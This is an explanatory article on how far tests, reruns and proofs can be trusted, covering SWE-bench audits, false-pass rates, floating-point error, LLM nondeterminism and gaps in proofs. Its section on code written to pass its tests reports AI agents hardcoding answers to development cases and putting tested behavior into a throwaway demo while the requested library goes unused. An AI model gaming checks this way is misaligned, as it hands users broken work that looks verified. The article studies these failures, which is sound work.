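A patch can resolve the reported issue and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 303 tasks in 75 Python projects. Each task includes a requirement from a real code review, such as naming the unsupported data type in an error message. One set of tests checks the bug fix and another checks the requirement.

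Four models produced 644 patches that passed the tests for the bug, but 221 of them (34.3 percent) broke the requirement. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, the share was 29.5 percent. The agents' instructions included the requirement. When the researchers left it out, about half of the passing patches broke it. These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks in which a natural fix could pass the tests for the bug and fail the tests for the requirement.

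In results published in March 2026, four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who had written them. Most of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers would have refused to merge roughly half of the passing ones, even after an adjustment for how inconsistent reviewers are.

For that adjustment, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. Dividing an agent's acceptance rate by 0.68 gives a fairer comparison, so a rate of 34 percent becomes 50 percent. This assumes that reviewers reject good AI-written patches about as often as good human ones. The five models' adjusted acceptance rates were still, on average, 24 percentage points lower than their pass rates on the tests.

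The maintainers gave a main reason for refusing each patch: it didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, which covers style, wordiness and ignoring the project's conventions. Only the first two would settle a dispute about whether a function is correct, so "about half" isn't an estimate of how many passing patches have bugs. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more patches with functional faults than its predecessor, while many of Claude 4 Opus's failures were only about quality.

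The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, so the result doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The maintainers had no automatic checks to help them, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Newer models still fall well short of maintainers' standards on harder work. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Open-source maintainers write the grading criteria, and a patch that fails an essential one scores zero. The best result was 45.5 percent, for Claude Opus 5.5. The benchmark also grades patches that would have failed any reasonable test, so this score can't be compared with the figure of one half.

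### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI's engineers audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found 59.4 percent of them faulty. In most of the faulty tasks, the tests could reject correct code. One task concerns a SymPy function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The developers' pull request fixed three issues with the function, and its tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

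A pass can be suspicious when the test requires something that isn't in the task description. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it had information about the parameter from Django's release notes.

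OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026, after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of them are broken. In one broken task, the agent has to print entries from a table of contents. The task text specifies the exact spacing, and its example begins with one space before a vertical bar. The hidden test requires two spaces, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

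The auditors didn't fully agree. An automatic filter had picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and 200 tasks were labeled broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Experienced engineers, five to a task, labeled 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. In 74 percent of cases, the engineers' judgments matched the fault categories the agents had assigned. The largest disagreement was about tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the most common fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1 percent.

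The 59.4 percent and 30 percent figures are shares of tasks, not the rates at which tests reject correct code. A broken task's tests may still accept many correct patches, and tests that check too little pass wrong code rather than reject correct code. The SWE-bench maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task whose tests had rejected a valid patch, though the patches weren't a random sample.

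Screening the tests probably helps. The designers of *SWE-sweep* (2026), a newer benchmark, screened out overly specific tests. Four people then reviewed the tests for 50 sampled bugs, and all four approved them for 47. Experts had also screened SWE-bench Verified, so screening alone doesn't guarantee good tests. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and the hidden requirements its tests assume.

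### From a share of wrong patches to a false-pass rate

Most of these studies report the share of passing patches that are wrong, which differs from the false-pass rate f, the share of wrong patches that pass. Calculating f also requires the number of wrong patches that failed, which an audit of passing patches leaves out.

The *SWE-ABS* scores allow a rough calculation, because they cover all 500 tasks. If the stronger tests are always right, 311 of the 394 patches from the top agent that passed the original tests were correct and 83 were wrong. If the 106 patches that failed the original tests were all wrong too, there were 189 wrong patches, and f, the share of wrong patches that passed, is 83/189, or 44 percent. The share of passing patches that were wrong is 83/394, or 21 percent.

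| Agent or model | Passed original tests | Passed stronger tests | Wrong among passing | False-pass rate f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked agent | 394 | 311 | 21% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 116 | 84 | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 | 28 | 30% | 3% |

As agents get stronger, a larger share of their wrong patches pass the tests, but a smaller share of their passing patches are wrong. Most patches from weak models fail at once, so few of their wrong patches pass. But weak models write so many wrong patches that those few still make up a large share of the passing ones. A strong agent's wrong patches are presumably closer to being right, so the tests are less likely to catch them. Passing the tests raises the probability that a patch is correct from 17 to 72 percent for GPT-4o and from 62 to 79 percent for the top agent.

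The disputed date function had a 0.7 probability of being correct before the check. With an f of 0.44, a pass raises that probability to about 0.84. Using the 21 percent as f would give 0.92 and understate the probability of a bug by half. The 0.84 is only a guide, because f comes from patches to large libraries and not from small new functions.

OpenAI's audits cast doubt on the assumption that every failed patch was wrong. If half of the top agent's 106 failed patches were correct, f would be 61 percent. The chance that one of its passing patches is correct would still be 79 percent, because that figure comes from the passing patches alone. The share of wrong patches among passing ones is therefore useful to someone whose case resembles the sample, but it can't replace f in the formula.

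In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both of the formula's rates for tests written by AI agents. They gathered patches for 619 tasks and used the official tests to classify 27,749 as correct and 54,830 as wrong. The tests by GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most wrong patches, 88.6 percent on average, but accepted only 50.2 percent of the correct ones. For the web server Caddy, it wrote a test that requires an error message when a certain setting is empty. That requirement isn't in the issue, and it causes the test to reject a correct patch.

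If nearly all runs gave a clear result, those rates put f at about 0.11 and s, the rate at which true claims pass, at 0.50. If the probability that the code is correct starts at 0.7, a pass raises it to 0.91. A failure lowers it only to 0.57, compared with 0.06 in the earlier example with better tests. The tests by Claude Opus 4.8 caught 74.1 percent of wrong patches and accepted 76.5 percent of correct ones, so a failure would lower the probability to 0.43. When an assistant's own test fails, then, the test is quite likely to be at fault. Lu and colleagues had dropped the easiest tasks, so agents' tests may do better on simple code.

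### Code written to pass the tests that judge it

SWE-bench hides its tests from the agents, but an assistant in an ordinary dispute has usually revised the code until its tests passed, which gives wrong code several chances to pass. If each wrong version of a function independently has a 5 percent chance of passing, and the assistant tries up to 15 wrong versions and stops at the first pass, the chance that one of them passes is $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or about 54 percent.

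Real revisions aren't independent, because each one responds to the last failure. That can lead to a proper fix or to code that handles only the tested case, which researchers call test overfitting. Choosing among many candidates carries a similar risk. Wu and colleagues cite a study of two older repair tools in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the tools accepted an early passing patch, widening their search led to fewer correct repairs.

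In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a patch for each of 449 SWE-bench Verified tasks and, separately, a test based on the issue. In 229 cases the patch passed the model's own test, but 50 of those patches (21.8 percent) then failed the benchmark's hidden tests.

For the other 220 tasks, the model had up to 15 rounds to revise the patch or the test until the patch passed the test. It succeeded on 22, usually by changing only the code, but 14 of those patches (63.6 percent) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 13 of 22 repaired patches failed.

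The jump from 21.8 to 63.6 percent isn't all due to overfitting. The repaired patches came from tasks where the first attempt had failed, so many of those tasks were probably harder, and some of the tests must have been wrong to begin with. Both figures are also the share of passing patches that were wrong, which is different from the false-pass rate. The difference is still large for someone deciding whether to trust a patch, since a patch that passed at the first attempt was right more than three quarters of the time, and one that passed only after repeated revision was right about a third of the time.

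Hiding the test from the model didn't solve the problem. When the model was told only whether the test had passed, and got no other help, it produced 14 passing patches, 8 of which failed the benchmark's hidden tests. Ahmed and colleagues also tried showing it the hidden tests. Of the 223 patches that then passed them, only 13 (5.8 percent) broke something that had worked before. The true rate could be higher, because tests the model has seen can't be used to check whether it overfitted to them.

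More recent agents have the same difficulty. In *AgentSWE*, where agents build other agents, the versions they selected scored 13.1 points better than the starting point on visible development cases but only 1.8 points better on held-out ones. One agent had written the answers to its two development cases into the code. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that between 5.6 and 18.8 percent of programs that passed every visible functional and security test failed the hidden ones. One of these programs, which checked web addresses, mishandled deeply nested subdomains.

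A gap between visible and hidden results can have other causes, such as harder hidden cases or noisy scoring. For a task on designing concrete buildings, *OWE-Bench* (2026) compared the agents' gap with the gap for the best known designs on the same cases. The agents' gap was larger, but about half of the excess was associated with building size, which counted for more in the hidden set.

Sometimes the tests pass even though the requested code is missing. In *Building to the Test* (2026), researchers asked agents to build a software library and let them use the tests as they worked. The agents put the tested behavior into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. A user would notice this only by checking whether the program calls the library.

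## Rounding, overflow and other effects of computer arithmetic

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the entry, and repeating. In the 1980s the computer scientist Jon Bentley published a version in his book *Programming Pearls*. He had proved it correct and tested it, but it had a bug that went unnoticed for two decades. Java's standard library contained the same bug for about nine years, until it broke someone's program (Bloch 2006, *Extra, Extra*).

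The faulty line computes the midpoint as `(low + high) / 2`. A signed 32-bit integer can't be larger than $2^{31}-1$, or 2,147,483,647. If `low` is 1.2 billion and `high` is 1.3 billion, the sum should be 2.5 billion, but in Java it wraps around to −1,794,967,296, which gives a midpoint of about −897 million. Java then stops with an error, and a C program may do anything. The bug only affects lists of roughly a billion entries or more. Nobody had lists that long in the 1980s, so Bentley's tests had no real chance of finding it.

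Bentley's proof relied on the line setting the midpoint to the average of the two ends, rounded down. The line does this for ideal integers, which have no upper limit, but the target claim was about a program that uses 32-bit integers, where the sum of the two ends can overflow. Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` avoids the overflow. Bloch also suggested a fix for C, but had to revise it in 2008 because the C standard didn't guarantee that it would work.

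The date function could fail in the same way. If it counted seconds since the start of 1980 in a signed 32-bit integer, the count would overflow on 19 January 2048.

### How rounding errors arise and grow

Most scientific software stores non-integers in a format called binary64, or double precision. A binary64 number has 53 significant binary digits, about 16 decimal ones, multiplied by a power of two. Monniaux (2008), in *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations*, explains that the governing standard, IEEE 754, specifies the result of each basic operation: it is the exact result, rounded by default to the nearest number the format can hold. Barring overflow and results extremely close to zero, a single operation therefore satisfies

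$$\text{computed} = \text{exact} \times (1+\delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u = 2^{-53} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-16}.$$

The number u is the unit roundoff.

The decimal 0.1 has no finite binary expansion, just as 1/3 has no finite decimal one. The stored versions of 0.1 and 0.2 are both slightly too large. Their sum lies exactly halfway between two neighboring binary64 numbers, and the rounding rule for ties selects the upper one, which prints as 0.30000000000000004. The stored version of 0.3 is the lower one. A check that 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3 therefore fails, even though the equation is true.

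The order of operations can also change the result. Around $10^{16}$, binary64 can represent only even integers, so $10^{16}+1$ rounds to $10^{16}$. As a result, $(10^{16}+1)-10^{16}$ gives 0, while $(10^{16}-10^{16})+1$ gives 1.

Adding n numbers one after another takes n − 1 additions, each with its own rounding error. As long as n is far below 1/u, the total error is at most about

$$(n-1)\,u\,\bigl(|x_1| + |x_2| + \dots + |x_n|\bigr).$$

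For a million numbers close to 1, this bound allows an error of about 0.0001 in a total of about a million. The actual error is usually smaller because individual errors partly cancel. The bound is much larger relative to the total when large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel. For $10^{16}$, 1 and $-10^{16}$, it allows an error of about 4.4 in a total of 1.

Subtracting nearly equal numbers removes their leading digits and leaves any rounding errors they already contained, an effect called cancellation. For example, the true value of $(1-\cos x)/x^2$ at $x = 10^{-8}$ is almost exactly 0.5, but the cosine differs from 1 by only $5 \times 10^{-17}$, so it rounds to 1 and the formula gives 0. The equivalent formula $2\sin^2(x/2)/x^2$ gives 0.5.

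Rewriting works there because the exact value barely changes when x changes slightly. Other problems are ill-conditioned, meaning that a tiny relative change in the inputs causes a large relative change in the exact answer. The condition number measures this magnification. For a sum, it is the total of the absolute values divided by the absolute value of the sum, or $2 \times 10^{16}$ in the example with $10^{16}$. If the inputs are measurements, or results already rounded by a computer, no rewriting of the formula can recover the lost digits. As a rough guide, a condition number of $10^k$ means losing k of the 16 digits.

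### Why the same code gives different digits

IEEE 754 governs single operations, but a program's source code doesn't always determine which operations run, or in what order. A program that adds a million numbers on several processor cores gives each core a share and then combines the partial sums. With a different number of cores, the shares and the rounding errors change. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes adding eight numbers, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders. This gave 102 different totals, all smaller than $10^{-16}$ in size.

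Many processors can compute $a \times b + c$ with one rounding instead of two, an operation called fused multiply-add. It is usually more accurate, but it can introduce an error in formulas such as $x^2 - y^2$. When $x$ and $y$ are equal, the processor may round one square and not the other, so the result can be a tiny nonzero number instead of zero.

Monniaux gives a stranger example from an older Intel floating-point unit, which kept numbers in 80-bit registers and rounded them to 64 bits only when the program moved them to memory. A test program squared $10^{308}$ and divided the result by $10^{308}$. The square overflows to infinity in binary64 but fits in the register. The program printed $10^{308}$ with compiler optimization on and infinity with it off. Adding a line to print the intermediate square made the optimized program print infinity too, so a programmer who added that line to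 investigate would have changed the result.

Compilers for current PCs mostly use a newer unit that doesn't have this extra precision. While both units were in use, a user of the programming language Objective Caml reported a bug because two versions of the same program gave slightly different results. The language was working properly, but one version used the old unit and the other used the new one.

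A difference in the last few digits is therefore weak evidence that either program is wrong. It matters more when a program uses the number to choose what to do next, because a tiny difference can then change that choice.

### Running an AI model again

Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At the temperature 0 setting, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so identical requests should produce identical text. But if the two highest scores are nearly equal, a rounding difference can swap their order, and everything after that token may change.

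Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Thinking Machines found that the answers differed because of batch size, not because processor cores finish in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When the researchers made that order independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change increased the time from 26 to 42 seconds.

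These differences can affect scores as well as wording. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, using several number formats. One model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant bits, but didn't vary in a 32-bit format. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers move the score a lot.

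The effect on a large multiple-choice exam seems to be much smaller. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that batch size, number format and chip type changed one small model's accuracy less than changing the date in its instructions did. The effect also depends on the kind of question. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) found that two or three of 20 answers to open-ended medical prompts diverged when requests shared a batch, but answers to a prompt that asked only for a number never did.

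Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, had newer commercial models judge whether documents about blood glucose meters satisfied a requirement, failed it or contained too little information to tell. Suzuki sent 70 prompts to 14 deployments (seven models, each through two services), five times on each of two days. Every deployment's output varied for at least one prompt, and 12 changed at least one verdict. Eight of them didn't accept temperature 0, so deliberate randomness probably explains part of the variation.

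Suzuki, whose company built a competing system designed to be reproducible, also ran a more controlled comparison on a single server with the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B. The model's answers were identical every time with batch-independent arithmetic, but without it the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the verdict varied on 5.

"I ran it again" can therefore mean two different things. If an assistant reruns an ordinary program on the same machine with the same settings, it will usually get the same digits, right or wrong, so the false-pass rate of that recheck is close to 1 among programs with a wrong formula. If the assistant asks a model the same question again, a different answer shows that the first was unstable, but not which one is right. Getting the same answer again isn't strong evidence that it's right. Suzuki didn't measure how many verdicts were wrong, but in the least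 stable deployment, two runs on the same day gave different verdicts only about 14 percent of the time, so most repeats would agree even if many of the verdicts were wrong.

### How close counts as equal

Since exact comparison causes false alarms, numerical tests usually accept a result if

$$|\text{actual} - \text{expected}| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol} \times |\text{expected}|.$$

The absolute tolerance, atol, matters most when the expected value is close to zero, and the relative tolerance, rtol, matters most when it is large. Both can be far too large or too small for a particular problem.

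KernelBench, a popular benchmark for AI-written GPU kernels (small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips), compares each kernel's output with a reference and sets both tolerances to 0.01 for 16-bit formats. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that an output of all zeros passes on 4 of 60 basic problems. One of them is softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. Each row in this problem has 393,216 entries, so a typical correct share is about 0.0000025, far below the tolerance.

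Two AI-written softmax kernels passed this way. One divided each row into chunks of 1,024 entries and made each chunk sum to 1, so the whole row summed to 384. Agarwal and colleagues treated it as their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3 percent of its output and appeared to run 283 times faster than the reference. They investigated it because that speedup was physically impossible. Checking that each row summed to 1 would have caught both errors.

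Agarwal and colleagues also produced false alarms. At one point they measured relative error by dividing by the expected value, or by $10^{-12}$ if the expected value was smaller. When the expected value was near zero, this turned ordinary rounding errors into very large relative errors, and three correct kernels appeared wrong by a factor of $10^{11}$.

Loose tolerances can hide simple mistakes. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted errors in nine kernels, such as a missing factor of one half or a missing square root. All nine passed a tolerance test that used one fixed input size. Tests with varied sizes and stricter tolerances caught all nine and passed all 15 correct kernels. Sarkar chose the bugs, so the results don't show how often AI-written kernels contain them.

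Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, examined 2,638 AI-written kernels that another project had already accepted. Of these, 39.5 percent failed checks that don't use a tolerance, such as whether repeated runs gave identical output. Most of the kernels that failed had replaced an infinity or a "not a number" value (the result of operations like 0/0) with an ordinary number. This can hide an earlier failure, but some kernels may not have been meant to handle such values. Without the check for this replacement, the figure is 8.7 percent. When Shah and Shrestha included checks that use tolerances, 62.1 percent of the kernels had at least one violation. These figures are shares of accepted kernels, not false-pass rates.

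Tightening the tolerance can catch more faults, but it can also reject correct results. Shah and Shrestha cite another experiment by Sarkar, in which calibrated tolerances raised the share of faulty cases caught from 73.2 to 82.4 percent but also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct cases, where the old tolerances had rejected none. Shah and Shrestha instead calculate the tolerance for sums from the rounding error they expect, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of terms. This ties the tolerance to the computation, but a wrong answer within the tolerance still passes.

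### When two precisions agree on a wrong answer

A common way to check for rounding trouble is to repeat a calculation with more digits. If the result hardly changes, it is probably accurate. In 1988 the mathematician Siegfried Rump published an example in which this fails:

$$f = 333.75\,b^6 + a^2\left(11a^2b^2 - b^6 - 121b^4 - 2\right) + 5.5\,b^8 + \frac{a}{2b},$$

with a = 77617 and b = 33096. An IBM mainframe gave 1.1726… in single, double and extended precision, with more digits each time. The correct value is −0.8274…, so even the sign was wrong.

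Rump had chosen a and b so that $a^2 = 5.5b^2 + 1$. Substituting this into the formula makes all the terms before the last one add up to exactly −2, so

$$f = -2 + \frac{77617}{66192} = -\frac{54767}{66192} \approx -0.8274.$$

The largest terms are about $7.9 \times 10^{36}$. A computer needs about 122 significant bits to keep the −2 when it combines terms that large. None of the three formats had that many, and in each of them the large terms happened to cancel to 0 instead of −2. Only the last fraction remained, so the extra precision produced more digits of that fraction.

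On a modern computer, the formula as usually typed gives about $-1.2 \times 10^{21}$ in binary64, which looks suspicious. But in 2002 Eugene Loh and William Walster found a slight rearrangement that gives 1.1726… in 32-bit, 64-bit and 128-bit formats. Agreement between precisions is useful evidence in most calculations, but it is much weaker evidence when both runs can lose the same term.

### Intervals and exact fractions

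Interval arithmetic keeps track of the possible error by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound. After every operation, it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. In binary64, $10^{16}+1$ becomes the interval from $10^{16}$ to $10^{16}+2$. Subtracting $10^{16}$ leaves the interval from 0 to 2, which contains the correct answer, 1. For Rump's formula, binary64 intervals would be too wide to determine the sign of f. With enough extra digits, the whole interval would lie below zero, which would prove that f is negative.

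With intervals, a pass is usually stronger evidence than a failure, which is the reverse of an ordinary test. If the whole interval lies below zero, the number is negative, provided the software works and computes the right formula. If the interval includes zero, the number may still be negative, because intervals are often wider than necessary. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, plain interval arithmetic gives x − x a range of −1 to 1 instead of exactly 0, because it treats the two copies of x as unrelated. Intervals also can't normally prove that two numbers are equal, only that they are close.

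Exact rational arithmetic can prove that two values are equal. It stores 0.1 as 1/10 and 0.2 as 2/10, so their sum is exactly 3/10. It also gives the exact answer to Rump's example. But the fractions can grow large, which can make long calculations very slow. The exact value of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 has a 40-digit denominator. Fractions also can't represent numbers like $\sqrt{2}$ or most values of sine and cosine exactly, so those need bounds or symbolic methods.

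### An exact calculation that didn't prove its theorem

Exact arithmetic doesn't help if the program computes the wrong thing. *Invertibility of a linearized Boussinesq flow* (2023) uses a computer to prove a technical result about the Boussinesq equations, which describe fluids with small density differences. The result supports a larger argument that solutions of these and related equations can develop infinities in finite time. The program works with exact fractions, an approach the paper describes as apparently the closest to a proof without a computer. *Communications in Mathematical Physics* published the paper in 2025 after peer review.

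Zheng (2026), in *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, compared the paper with its code and found harmless misprints and 11 defects that affect the proof. None of the 11 was a rounding error.

| Kind of defect | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing terms or factors | 3 | The code leaves out two blocks of a sum that the paper says it computes |
| False error bounds | 2 | The allowance for the rest of an infinite sum is too small |
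| Wrong constants or arithmetic | 2 | A test is five times weaker than the proof requires |
| Wrong signs or directions | 2 | The proof uses a lower bound where it needs an upper bound |
| Wrong index | 1 | The code uses coefficient 24 where it needs coefficient 25 |
| Wrong test condition | 1 | A loop meant to test each coefficient tests the whole list instead |

The last defect was in a loop that was supposed to raise a flag if any coefficient had the wrong sign. The programmer left out the index that selects one coefficient at a time. In MATLAB, the language of the code, a condition on a whole list counts as true only if it holds for every entry, so the loop could never flag a list with both positive and negative coefficients, the case it was meant to catch. Zheng says only that the program hadn't checked the signs, not that any coefficient had the wrong one.

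Rerunning the code would reproduce all these defects. Correcting only the wrong index would not be enough, because later steps use results computed from it. Those steps would have to run again, with their own defects fixed too. The journal version corrected none of the 11 defects.

Some of the inequalities in the computation are false as stated, and others may be true but lack a valid check. Zheng's audit doesn't refute the theorem, though, and Zheng plans to publish a corrected proof that relies less on computers.

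Zheng used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search the code and write scripts, then checked every finding against the source and the numerical findings with exact arithmetic as well. The audit's claims are easier to recheck than the proof. For example, the code adds the first 500 terms of an infinite sum and allows 0.0002 for the remaining terms. Zheng showed that each of the next eleven terms is larger than $\frac{3}{4000} \times \frac{4}{165}$, so together they exceed 0.0002. Anyone can confirm this with a short program that uses exact fractions.

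## Gaps in proofs written in ordinary language

Most mathematical proofs are prose proofs, which contain no code. Mathematicians write them for other mathematicians in ordinary language and formulas, and rechecking one means reading it. A *gap* is a step that, as written, doesn't follow from what comes before it. Nearly every published proof has gaps by this definition, because writers leave out what they expect readers to supply.

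Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009), in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture*, list what someone has to add before a computer can check a prose proof: steps that a mathematician would find obvious, arguments that the author left to the reader, and background knowledge. Even school algebra has such steps. A textbook may state that $b^2 \ge 4ac$ whenever $ax^2+bx+c=0$ has a real solution x, and move on. A reader who wants the reason can use the identity

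$$b^2-4ac = (2ax+b)^2 - 4a(ax^2+bx+c).$$

The square can't be negative, and the last bracket is zero because x solves the equation.

A prose proof also relies on results from other papers. In October 2026 OpenAI released a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that the proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had yet confirmed. Someone who reads all 62 pages and finds no gap has checked only that the theorem holds if those two results do.

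Experts also share conventions that they don't always restate. Authors differ on whether 0 is a natural number, for example, so a lemma about "all natural numbers" might not cover 0 even if a later proof needs that case.

Writing out every step would make proofs unreadable, and it used to take a great deal of work. Hales and colleagues estimated in 2009 that a complete formal version of one long proof would take about twenty work-years.

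### A false step that looks sound

Consider the step "f′(0) > 0, so f is increasing near 0". The derivative f′(0) is the slope of the graph at 0, and it seems obvious that a graph with an upward slope at a point must rise around that point. But take

$$f(x) = x + 2x^2\sin(1/x), \qquad f(0)=0.$$

The slope at 0 is the limit of

$$\frac{f(h)-f(0)}{h} = 1 + 2h\sin(1/h)$$

as h shrinks to 0. The last term is never larger in size than 2|h|, so the limit is 1 and f′(0) > 0.

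Now choose a whole number n ≥ 1 and compare f at two points to the right of 0:

$$a = \frac{1}{2\pi n + \pi/2}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{2\pi n - \pi/2}.$$

Here a is smaller than b. The sine is 1 at a and −1 at b, so $f(a) = a + 2a^2$ and $f(b) = b - 2b^2$. Since $a^2+b^2 \ge 2ab$ and $b-a = \pi ab$,

$$f(a)-f(b) = 2(a^2+b^2)-(b-a) \ge (4-\pi)ab > 0.$$

So f(a) > f(b) even though a < b. For n = 1, f drops from about 0.160 at x = 0.127 to 0.122 at x = 0.212. Increasing n brings both points arbitrarily close to 0, so f isn't increasing on any interval around 0.

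The definition of f′(0) compares f(x) only with f(0). A positive f′(0) guarantees that f is above f(0) just to the right of 0 and below it just to the left, but it doesn't determine how f compares at two points on the same side. The step holds if the derivative is continuous at 0, which is true of every polynomial, so a reader who tries it on a few familiar functions will find nothing wrong. Numerical tests on this f would expose the error quickly, because the slope is negative at about a third of the points near 0, but it is hard to think of such a function.

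What the error does to a theorem depends on how the proof uses the step. There are three possible outcomes:

- **Someone fills the gap.** If the theorem is about polynomials, the author only has to add that their derivatives are continuous.
- **The proof fails, but the theorem is true.** Suppose f has a derivative everywhere from 0 to 1, with f′(0) > 0 and f′(1) < 0. The theorem is that the slope is zero somewhere in between. A proof might argue that f increases near 0 and decreases near 1, so its highest point lies strictly inside, where the slope must be zero. The first part of that argument is false. The theorem is still true, and here the repair is easy, because the highest point can't be at 0 if f is above f(0) just to the right of it. The same reasoning rules out 1.
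- **The theorem is false.** Suppose it claims that f never takes the same value twice close to 0. The example refutes this. On the way from f(0) = 0 up to f(a), the function passes through the value f(b), and it takes that value again at b.

It can take years to learn which outcome applies. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes submitting a proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different positive square numbers. Rewriting it in the proof assistant Lean showed that the whole argument depended on a claim that the manuscript had never proved and that may be true or false.

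Experts sometimes disagree about whether a proof has a gap. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted a proof of the *abc* conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap at one corollary, and they thought no small change could repair it. Mochizuki rejected their reading. His institute's journal published the proof in 2021, with Mochizuki excluded from the decision. Fukui reports that mathematicians as a whole have not accepted it.

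### Common kinds of error

| Error | Example | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sign error | "−2x < 6, so x < −3" | Dividing by −2 reverses the inequality, so x > −3 |
| Reversed condition | "n is even, so 4 divides n" | Multiples of 4 are even, but 6 is even and not a multiple of 4 |
| Missing case | "x² = xy, so x = y" | x could be 0 |
| Misquoted lemma | "A continuous function has a largest value on any interval" | The lemma requires an interval that includes its endpoints; f(x) = x has no largest value on 0 < x < 1 |
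| Exchanged limits | "For xⁿ, it doesn't matter whether x goes to 1 or n goes to infinity first" | Taking x to 1 from below first gives 1; taking n to infinity first gives 0 |

The false step about f′(0) is a misquoted lemma. The correct lemma requires a positive slope throughout an interval, not just at one point.

Filling in a missing case can take a very long proof. In 1983 mathematicians announced that they had finished classifying the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, but one family of cases was still open. Fukui recounts that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

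### Errors in well-known proofs

The four-color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colors. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians believed it for 11 years.

Kempe removed a region, colored the rest of the map, and then looked for a color for the missing region. The hard case is a region with five neighbors that use all four colors. Suppose the neighbors are, in order around it, red, blue, red, yellow and green. Kempe could try to free blue by swapping blue and yellow throughout the connected patch of blue and yellow regions that contains the blue neighbor. This fails only if a chain of blue and yellow regions joins the blue and yellow neighbors. He could also try swapping blue and green in the same way, which fails only if a chain of blue and green regions joins the blue and green neighbors.

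Each chain walls off one of the red neighbors. Kempe therefore swapped colors inside each walled-off area, changing one red neighbor to yellow and the other to green, which freed red. Either swap is safe by itself, but the two chains can cross at a blue region, and then one swap can recolor part of the chain that was walling off the other. Two regions with a common border can then both end up red.

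In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which Kempe's method fails. The map can still be colored with four colors, so it showed that the proof was flawed without disproving the theorem. Heawood used the valid part of Kempe's argument to prove that five colors are always enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer, and their proof still used Kempe's chains.

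Kempe's error lasted 11 years in a proof of a famous theorem. In a talk, *Univalent Foundations* (Voevodsky, 2014), the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky described two errors in his own work that had lasted about 7 and 24 years. One was in a paper from 1992–93 on motivic cohomology, a tool in algebraic geometry. From 1993 on, several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used its results. Voevodsky discovered that a key lemma was false only when he lectured on the paper in 1999–2000, while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. A weaker and more complicated lemma was enough for every application, and a corrected version came out in 2006. Voevodsky's explanation was that a technical argument that is hard to check, resembles correct ones and comes from a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail".

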